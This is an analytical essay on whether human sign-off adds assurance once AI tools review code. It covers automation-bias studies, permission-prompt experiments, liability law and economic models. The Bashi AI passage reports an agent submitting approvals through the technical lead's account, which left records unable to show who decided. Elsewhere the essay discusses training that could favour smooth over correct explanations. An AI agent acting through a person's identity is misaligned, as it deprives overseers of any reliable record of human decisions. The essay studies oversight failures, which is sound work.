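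Reviewers sometimes miss the same bug because they all lack the same fact. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five short functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function, when recognising the bug required knowledge of the business. In all five reviews of a function that interpolates rates, Claude missed the bug in the interpolation method, raised an irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the code correct. The range was just as wide across four models from three families.

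These experiments used tests derived from a specification as the alternative, but the researchers wrote those tests to target the bugs they had planted. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a specification written in advance would have covered those bugs.

### How much do people catch after the machine?

The 82.1% figure from CRBugBench would imply that people catch 36% of what the best AI reviewer misses, more than the attentive person in the table catches. But this also depends on the equal split. If human reviewers had caught a quarter of the known bugs instead of half, the same AI results would imply 16%. Those reviewers also worked before an AI had checked the change and perhaps declared it sound. Experiments on people who work with AI give a better idea of how people review after an AI has.

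Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors, and collected 72 reviews. Developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review that GPT-4 had written, and some with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

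Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews reported more issues than unaided developers, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The median reviewer found half of the planted problems with or without the help. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of them on average, so the developers using those reviews added very little. They kept 89% of what the AI had reported and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. As a group, the unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, and those with GPT-4's reviews on 371.

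Developers given the complete list of planted problems usually reported them all, but they took about as long as those who worked unaided, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. People who check an AI's findings before signing off may therefore save little time, even when the AI is perfect.

The 42% is out of date because GPT-4 is far weaker than today's AI reviewers, but a reviewer's comments may still affect where people look. If a current reviewer catches 72% and the person again looks mainly where it pointed, the result will be better than either achieved in 2024, though the person will still add little.

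In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when automatic checks report no problem. They recruited 36 people who could program in Python, and each used a coding agent to build six small features. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

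Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed and rated their confidence in the solution, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it, so even a sincerely confident sign-off would have been almost no evidence that the defect was fixed.

Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 tasks, but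 they overlooked what it meant in five of those and recognised the defect but failed to repair it in another four. They succeeded in the remaining 26, and in two more tasks where they found the defect in other ways, for a total of 28.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed. Success also depended on the defect, with rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Because the tasks were so short and the defects so few, we can infer little about professional review from the overall rate of 39%. Everyone worked with an agent, so we also can't tell how many of the misses were due to working with one.

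In a survey of 116 engineers for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

### A thousand people and one dangerous command

The largest experiment concerned permission prompts. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running many commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object when asked about something they have a view on.

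Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most approval prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also published the overlap, which is enough to calculate the share *c* from the earlier formula. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, or about 5%. The testers were even less effective on the commands the classifier missed than on dangerous commands in general. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the proportion of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

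The 5% may well not apply to code review. The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, a prompt gives people much less information than a pull request, and Anthropic was promoting its own product. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the study is one of the few that measured what a person adds to a machine check, and in it people added almost nothing.

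### Automation bias and the tired supervisor

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag. A reviewer shows it by approving a false finding because the AI reported it, or by overlooking a defect because the AI did not. Overlooking defects matters more for sign-off, since residual defects are the ones the AI did not flag. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment showed this form of the bias when they kept to the lines that GPT-4 had marked.

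If an AI reviewer is nearly always right about small, self-contained changes, it makes sense for an engineer to read those quickly and spend the time elsewhere. Relying on the AI becomes a bias when engineers are just as relaxed about changes it reviews poorly, such as large ones that depend on knowledge from outside the diff.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this relaxation is built into the supervisor's job. Someone overseeing an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Because most steps are fine, people slip into quick, habitual judgements and find it hard to return to careful thought when a bad step arrives. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's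 "ironies of automation" from 1983. The better a system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare case when they have to step in. The paper extends this to a long-term loss of skill as well as a short-term loss of attention.

They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour smooth explanations over correct ones, making the next round of supervision even harder. They infer this possibility from related research and don't show that it has happened with coding agents.

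Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the short-term claim. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start.

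Other evidence suggests the decline isn't inevitable. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did their tasks in two rounds and saw their results in between. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they chose better things to check and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the study contained traps. Even so, they got better at supervising an agent by doing it and finding out what they had missed. In ordinary work, an engineer who approves a defective change may not find out for months, if ever.

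In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. That distinction is fair for permission prompts. But a pull request waits until someone reads it, so the length of the queue strains a reviewer's attention more than the agent's speed does.

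### Can the human check be made stronger?

One response is to use the AI's ranking of its findings to tell people where to look. AI reviewers rank their findings well. In CRBugBench, 89% of the bugs they found were among their first three findings, so a busy engineer loses little by reading only the top of the list. This saves time on the 720 defects the AI caught, but it doesn't help anyone find the 280 the AI missed, and it may draw attention away from them.

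Ranking the changes by how likely the AI is to have missed something would be more useful. Yang and colleagues recommend more human effort for large and mixed changes, and tools that highlight the parts the AI is least certain about. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for the whole life of a pull request, with specialised agents at each stage and people deciding at set points, but nobody has yet tested the design as a whole.

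Another response is to slow the reviewer down deliberately. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, or answer a question such as which assumption their approval rests on. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. This should make the person's misses more independent of the AI's, which makes a second check useful. But the person has to do a full review, so the company gets better assurance without saving any human time. People also tend to dislike systems that slow them down.

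Cruder kinds of friction may achieve little. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a study in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed short pieces of code, some with planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. An engineer can satisfy a rule like that by commenting on a variable's name rather than the bug.

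The third reply is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planted errors can also measure the share *c* for a given team. If 50 planted defects get past a company's AI reviewer and its engineers catch 10 of them, the company can estimate that its engineers catch 20% of the defects the AI misses.

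The planted errors should be ones that slip past the AI. Errors that it would have caught are probably easier to spot than the real defects it misses, so using them will overstate how well engineers catch those defects. The spread from 8% to 75% between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how much the choice of error can matter. The company must also remove every planted error before release. Staff may come to resent the tests as surveillance, or learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

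Planted errors might also keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the result holds up, an occasional planted error would not be enough, because its effect would wear off after a single correct change.

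### When the machine checks every step

Formal proof is the most extreme division of labour between machine and person. An engineer or an AI writes a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, then a proof that the program does it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. A proof of the tax fix would cover every basket that the statement describes, rather than the one or the hundred that a test would use.

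The person doesn't need to read the proof, because the checker rejects it if any step is invalid, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI produced it. If the checker is sound, a program whose proof it accepts has none of the defects that the statement rules out, so nobody has to estimate the checker's recall, as they would an AI reviewer's.

The statement itself may still be wrong. Suppose a basket holds three items with 1.5 cents of tax on each, and halves round up. Rounding the tax on each item gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 cents. Rounding once, on the total of 4.5 cents, gives 5. If the engineer states that the program must add up the rounded tax on each item, the machine can validly prove that the shop's old, faulty code meets that statement, and customers will still pay a cent too much.

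A statement can also be true but too weak. "The tax is never negative" holds for the correct program, for the faulty one, and for a program that always charges nothing. Or a statement can rest on assumptions that fail in practice, such as every item in a basket having the same tax rate. A proof that covers only such baskets is no reason to trust the program on other baskets, and a person who sees "proved" may not notice the condition.

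Checking a statement is often easier than checking a program, because the statement can be much shorter and says what should happen without saying how. But people aren't reliably good at it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Samuel Kaufman and others titled *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a small specification, a line stating what must be true at some point in a program. If engineers ask an AI to write the statement as well as the program and the proof, they may approve a wrong statement as confidently as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* handed over defective code.

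The same habits that exposed silent defects in that study would help here. An engineer can work out the tax on a few tricky baskets by hand, using the tax rule rather than the code, and see whether the statement gives the same answers. They can also look for the worst program that would still satisfy the statement. Both checks require someone who knows what the shop owes the tax authority, which the proof checker has no information about.

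## What does a signature commit an engineer to?

Every check misses some defects, so an engineer who signs for software will sometimes sign for a release that goes wrong. What happens to the engineer then depends on who wrote the change, who approved it, who has to answer for it inside the company, and who is legally liable for the harm, roles that a single click on "approve" does not distinguish.

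### Who answers for a bad release

Suppose the online shop's tax fix fails. The new code correctly rounds once, on the total, but it charges the whole basket at one tax rate. Anyone who buys a book and a bottle of wine together pays too much. The AI reviewer misses the error, a colleague approves the change, and the shop overcharges customers for three weeks.

A coding agent wrote the faulty lines, but the platform names the engineer who instructed it as the author, although that engineer may never have read them. The colleague approved the change. Inside the company, the technical lead may have more to explain than either of them if the lead decided that tax changes needed only one approval and turned down a request to involve the finance team. Customers will want their money back from the shop, which charged them, whoever wrote or approved the code.

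*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) separates blame inside a company from liability outside it. If a bug only costs the company money, a scapegoat may at worst be fired. If it creates a legal liability, a court may want to hold a person responsible, and Seemann imagines a judge who can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the engineer who signed off on the release. The essay's real example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, gives this scenario only limited support, because Volkswagen's software deliberately made diesel cars look cleaner in tests than they were on the road. Honestly missing a bug is very different from taking part in a fraud, though gross carelessness with people's safety can also be a crime.

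The supplier of the AI reviewer will probably cite its contract. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms of seven providers. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it, but its documentation describes a product that does this evaluation and records the result as an approval. The "user" is the customer who accepted the terms, which at the shop would normally be the company, not the engineer. Farrag and Saber also found nothing in the documentation they collected that would record whether the customer had done the evaluation. A customer who wants to share the loss has to negotiate different terms or buy liability cover.

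### What EU law requires of manufacturers

EU law places the main duties on the company that makes a product. The new Product Liability Directive, which governs products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer if defective software injures them or damages their property or private data, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. This may include a freelance developer who sells an app, but it doesn't include an employee who approved the last change.

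A careful approval is therefore no defence for the company if its software was defective and hurt someone. The approval matters more afterwards, when the company decides whether anyone did their job badly. The shop's customers couldn't use the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. They would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require manufacturers of products such as apps and connected devices to design them securely, deal with vulnerabilities and keep technical evidence that they have done so. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* points out that these duties are the same when AI writes the code, though Sonar sells code-checking tools and so has a commercial interest in saying this.

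Banks and other regulated firms already work on a similar principle. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, a proposal for overseeing coding agents in regulated industries, notes that an institution remains responsible for the code it runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Approving a change at work does not normally transfer the company's liability to the engineer. An employer can still dismiss an engineer for careless work, and national law decides when the employer can recover a loss from an employee.

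### What a Linux sign-off certifies

The Linux kernel includes code from strangers all over the world, so no single employer can answer for all of it. Whoever submits code adds a "Signed-off-by" line to show that they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where the code came from. The signer certifies that they wrote the code, built it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or received it from someone who had certified the same. They also confirm that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence, and accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution.

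The certificate contains no promise that the code works. Someone who submits a badly broken change that they wrote themselves can sign it truthfully.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for AI tools and the contributors who use them, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't grant a licence or be held responsible for a false statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licensing rules, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

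The line still certifies only the code's origin, while the duty to review comes from the project's policy on AI. A maintainer who sees the line on an AI-written change knows that the submitter was supposed to read the code, but can't tell whether they did, and even a careful reader may have missed a bug. Licensing may also be harder to vouch for than it used to be, because people usually remember copying a function from another project but can't easily tell whether a model has reproduced one from its training data.

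The Linux kernel guide also has rules for AI assistants used to find and fix bugs. Unless a bug is trivial, the assistant must try to reproduce it, then write a fix and test it. If it couldn't reproduce the bug or build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. The assistant must never send anything itself. The human who signs therefore receives the code with a list of what nobody has checked, which is more useful than another assurance that everything passed.

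Many other projects also require a human to be involved. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The kernel's rule names a person, who must then find the time and knowledge themselves. The EU AI Act goes further for AI systems it classes as "high-risk" by dividing responsibility for making oversight possible between two parties.

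The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

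The deployer, which uses the system, must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A company would fall short if it gave the job to an expert who couldn't overrule the system or a manager who didn't understand it. Both articles put their duties on the provider or the deployer, and neither makes the overseer personally liable for a fault they miss.

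These articles do not cover ordinary code review just because an AI system did it. Under draft European Commission guidelines, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product-safety laws, or if its intended use is on a list annexed to the Act. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes assessing people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and examining asylum claims, but not reviewing code. Farrag and Saber also found nothing in the Act's classification that makes coding agents high-risk. Mistral AI's *Vibe Code* page describes the company's coding product as not high-risk, though this is the company's own assessment.

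A bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants is on the high-risk list, so the bank will need competent people to oversee its use. But an AI reviewer that reads the scoring system's code doesn't become high-risk just because the scoring system is.

A company that used an AI reviewer's findings to rate its engineers would probably bring the reviewer within the rules for high-risk systems, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. It is less clear whether the rules cover a tool that reviews code for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft examples class an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but none of them concerns a tool that reviews the code for traffic lights. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that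 the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A general code reviewer seems to fall outside that definition, but it is harder to say whether one sold specifically to catch dangerous faults in traffic-control code would too.

The rules do not yet apply even to the systems on the list. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they will apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The July amendment moved the first date back from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

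Companies that use AI reviewers do have one weaker duty, which applies to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. They must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. Before the amendment, they had to ensure that staff had enough of it. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms. Training engineers to recognise what their AI reviewer tends to miss would be a sensible way to comply.

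### When the record can't show who decided

A company might give its approvers all the training and authority they need and still be unable to show that a person made the decision. Bashi AI had this problem with 71 of its 263 merges in the first half of October 2026, because an agent had submitted their only approvals through the technical lead's account.

Manji, the lead, searched the saved logs of agent sessions for the commands behind these approvals. The logs recorded which session had submitted each approval, but not whether Manji or the agent had decided to approve the change. For 57 of the 71 approvals, the change also had markers of agent involvement. In those cases, an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but the platform recorded two people, an author and an approver. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

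An engineer had approved the other 192, but that doesn't show that anyone read them closely. Manji asked both engineers how strongly they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of the agent-built pull requests. One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. They were less sure they could tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request, and answered 2 and 3.

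Both said their review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or values at the edge of the permitted range. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated check. Neither saw much value in rereading what the machines had already confirmed. An engineer who does this kind of testing before signing adds evidence of their own.

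The study covers one start-up, and Manji was both its author and its main subject. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers who answered the questions, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. The logs came only from Manji's machine, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% figure therefore can't be generalized to other companies. But the same uncertainty about who decided can arise wherever agents act through people's accounts and the platform records only the account.

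Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only people's approvals towards the required number. Any record of who decided should come through a channel that agents can't use, because otherwise an agent could write the evidence for its own approval. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not yet separated the identities.

### The moral crumple zone

If one of the 71 changes had caused serious harm, the platform's record would have pointed to Manji, who had set up the arrangement and could have changed it. Other signers have much less power, and can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, as Farrag and Saber summarise the idea, the nearest human operator bears the responsibility for a failure over which they had little real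 control. The technology and the organisation behind it bear less responsibility than they should.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to make sense of confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the role of the automation, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them at the hardest point of the flight.

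The colleague who approved the shop's tax fix could end up in a similar position, with forty other changes to approve that day and nobody to ask about tax rates. Seemann compares such approvers to drivers. In June 2026 Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system on the condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible and pays attention. Seemann predicts that people will "play the odds". If the system is nearly always right, a driver who looks away usually gets away with it, and so does an engineer who approves without reading. The rule establishes who is to blame, but it may do little to make people pay attention.

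A good reply is that naming a person can improve the decision itself. Someone who expects to answer for a release has a reason to ask for better evidence before it goes out, and colleagues know whom to warn. If that person can refuse, whoever wants the release has to persuade them. This only works if the person has time to review the release, enough information to judge it, and the power to say no.

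A survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues offers some support for it. The practitioners mostly did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answered questions, and an identifiable owner after the merge. When these were missing, reviewers had to do the explaining and checking themselves. But the survey covers what reviewers want, and doesn't show that software with a named owner has fewer defects.

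Being able to refuse achieves little on its own. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands could refuse, and most let the command through.

Elish's worry and the reply are compatible, because they describe people in different circumstances. Which one applies in practice depends on whether companies keep paying for the circumstances the reply requires. A company in a hurry has every reason to keep the signature, which costs almost nothing, and cut the engineer's time, which is expensive. The record will look the same either way, so the reply holds only where somebody checks that signers still have what they need.

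### What a meaningful sign-off requires

The record must show that a person made the decision and what they decided about. The Bashi AI case shows why an account name isn't enough. The approval should also apply to the exact version that the company releases, since a later edit may change what the person agreed to. If the person wants something fixed first, they should withhold approval until it's fixed.

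The signature also needs a stated meaning, as the kernel's has. Manji suggests that a team define what a person's approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that they had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line. That claim is modest but honest, and an auditor or a colleague can decide how much to rely on it.

To make even that claim, the signer has to know both the AI reviewer's weak points and the subject of the change. A database specialist may be qualified to approve a change to the shop's storage but not one to its tax rules.

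Time is the easiest condition to test because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to examine a typical change and has three hours a day for approvals, which is enough for nine changes. If 40 arrive, the engineer's signature on at least 31 of them can mean only that they trust the automated checks. The company can hire more approvers, let fewer changes through, or record those 31 as approved by machine. If it instead asks for 40 signatures and calls them all reviews, it sets the engineer up to take the blame for faults they had no time to find.

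The power to refuse is harder to verify. A low rate of refusals may mean that the changes are good, that the engineers are tired, or that managers punish anyone who holds up a release. At Bashi AI, reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the company began to enforce its approval rule, up from 2.7%. Manji takes this as a sign that some reviewers objected, but not as a sign of how closely they read. Planted defects would measure attention better. To check whether engineers can refuse without being punished, a company could look at what happened to the last few who did.

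Finally, people should answer for what they controlled. The engineer who approved the tax fix should answer for what they could reasonably have found in the time they had. Whoever decided that tax changes needed only one approval, and whoever set the deadline, should answer for those decisions. Older professions also tie signatures to control. A licensed engineer may seal work only after having "responsible charge" of it, which means a required degree of direct control, and an audit partner signs for work that a team has done under the partner's direction.

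Some of this can be built into the tools. For the riskiest changes, Kang's framework would have a person approve the agent's plan before it writes any code, and then authorise the release. The system would record who they were, when they reviewed the change and why they approved it. It would also track how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything, to catch approvers who have stopped paying attention. Kang, who works for a consultancy, estimates that matching oversight to risk this way would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of working with agents, but the estimate comes from a model, not from a company that has tried it.

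For the tax fix, a meaningful sign-off could be two sentences long: "I worked out the tax on six baskets by hand, two of them with mixed rates, and the program gave the same answers. I have not read the agent's tests." An engineer who tried to write the first sentence truthfully would have found the bug.

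## Why would human work move towards sign-off, and why might it not stay there?

An engineer might take fifteen minutes to work out the tax on six baskets by hand. Whether a company will pay for that time depends on how much it costs, what it prevents, and who bears the loss if nobody does the check. Economists have begun to model this choice, and some expect that employers will increasingly pay people to check what machines produce and take responsibility for it.

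### One cost falls faster than the other

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their model on two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) They arrange all tasks on a line from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. For a task at position *i*, the cost of having an agent do it is

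*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i* / *K*

where *K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of having a person verify the result is

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

where *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and *S* is the checker's experience. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task but leaves the cost of verification unchanged.

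The delay *t* is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from building, and years for a bad investment. For the shop's tax fix, it was the three weeks in which customers paid too much. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. An engineer on $100 an hour who needs half an hour costs $50, while a specialist on $250 an hour who needs fifteen minutes costs $62.50. Verification gets more expensive with experience if pay rises faster than speed.

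A company gives a task to an agent when *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the wage *w*. It can afford to verify the result when *c*<sub>H</sub> is below *B*, the most it will pay for checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The software examples here are illustrative.

| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe Industrial Zone: a routine bug fix with good tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a pension forecast whose errors surface in ten years |
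| **A person is cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: tracing an odd hardware fault, which plainly stops once someone has fixed it | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding what the company should build over the next decade |

As *K* grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If people can't afford to verify one of these tasks, it falls in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company can save money by using agents without checking their work.

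Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can understate the danger because the two shares may cover different tasks. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is only 10 percentage points. But if just 30% of tasks meet both conditions, another 30% are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to verify it.

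The paper predicts that work will become a "sandwich". People called directors decide what they want and set limits, agents carry it out, and people called liability underwriters look for hidden risks and answer for the result. An engineer who signs off on machine checks is an underwriter, while one who writes the specification for the tax fix is a director. So even this model, which makes verification central, doesn't predict that people will only verify.

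Practitioners describe a similar problem. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) draws on eight sources, seven of them by practitioners, to argue that AI speeds up the production of code but does not increase people's capacity to review it. If reviewing and repairing the output takes more time than the agent saved, the team is worse off. Garousi gathered these sources in the summer of 2025, so they are a poor guide to today's agents.

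### What the model assumes

Some of the paper's conclusions follow from its equations, while others go into the equations at the start or appear only in the discussion.

| Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents become cheaper than people at every task | Derived, by assuming that *K* grows without limit and the wage stays fixed |
| People can't verify more agent work than their total capacity for verification allows | True by definition |
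| Expertise shrinks as agents take over routine work | Derived, by assuming that people keep their expertise through work or practice and that agents reduce the work |
| Having AI check AI creates false confidence | Assumed, through a large penalty for shared errors |
| Companies check more when they bear more of the losses | Derived, in a brief sketch of a company's choice |
| People become directors and underwriters | Argued in words |

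Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as execution rather than verification, so human verification is whatever machines can't yet check. This definition makes it easy to say that people will remain the bottleneck in verification, but it doesn't settle how much work that will be, which could fill most of an engineer's week or one afternoon a month.

The delay *t* also combines the cost of checking with the cost of bearing the risk afterwards. Someone might spend ten minutes checking a pension forecast and then be responsible for it for ten years. The model treats this as expensive verification, although the expense comes from the long exposure to loss rather than the checking. A company could pay an engineer to check the forecast and an insurer to cover the risk over the ten years.

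### Monperrus's case for approving only the exceptions

Monperrus argues for a similar division of labour on different grounds. He argues that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost, and that requiring people to review all agent-written code provides no real assurance and asks for more than they can keep up with. He concludes that people should approve only high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. He reports no new experiment, so his case depends on how well supported each premise is.

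#### Can agents serve every goal?

Monperrus bases his premise about finding defects partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair reported faults in open-source projects. By late 2025 the best agents solved over 70% of the tasks in the version with checked solutions. But writing a repair that passes tests is different from noticing what is wrong with someone else's repair. CRBugBench supports his premise better, because the best AI reviewer found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, though it also missed some that people had caught.

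Agents can clearly enforce common standards, and linters already did much of this before them. The premise is weaker for the two goals that concern what people know. An agent can write an explanation of every change, but people learn nothing from explanations they don't read. Monperrus concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead. Those also take paid hours, which his cost comparison leaves out. He lists team awareness as a goal but never separately argues that agents can provide it.

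#### Does mandatory human review provide any assurance?

Monperrus says that human review used to be an independent check on a human author, and that this justification no longer holds when an agent writes the code. This seems backwards, because a person is probably more independent of an AI author than another AI is.

His better reason is that agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors may not be visible in a diff, so a reviewer unwilling to examine them thoroughly approves whatever looks right. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports this for hurried approvals. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* repaired some of the silent defects, and the engineers at Bashi AI found problems by testing changes against real data. The evidence supports the claim that quick reading adds little, but not the broader claim that human review adds nothing.

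#### Can human review keep up?

Suppose a company merges 30,000 changes a day, and a person spends five minutes approving each. The approvals would take 2,500 hours a day, which is eight hours of work for 313 people. At $100 an hour, they would cost $250,000 a day.

Whether this is too much depends on how many developers the company has. With 3,000, each would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals, about a tenth of an eight-hour day. Monperrus reports that developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their time on review. So the company could keep up, but only if each change took five minutes to approve. A developer who needed twenty minutes per change would spend four times as long on approvals. If agents then doubled their output, the time spent on approvals would also double.

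This premise holds for careful reading of every change at high volume. But the company can't use it to decide which changes people should stop reading, and the company could also merge fewer changes.

#### Has the balance of costs and benefits flipped?

Monperrus calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". The first two terms are too generous, since Opus 5 took about ten minutes per review in CRBugBench, and repeated reviews by one model can find different bugs. Still, each Opus 5 review cost $2.97, much less than the $8.33 for a five-minute human approval at $100 an hour.

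He also argues that human review becomes less valuable as agents miss fewer defects, while its cost stays the same. He is right about the trend, but he doesn't calculate when review stops being worth its cost. That point varies between code changes, because an unnoticed bug in an internal report does less harm than one in a payment system.

#### What about shared blind spots?

Monperrus answers this objection by proposing specialised AI reviewers for security, and cites evidence that recent models can beat traditional analysis tools at identifying vulnerabilities. A specialist may well find more, but the vulnerabilities it misses could still be the same ones missed by the agent that wrote the code. A company would have to compare what the two miss to find out. He would also require several agents to agree, as a guard against missed defects in general, but that doesn't help when they all miss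 the same bug.

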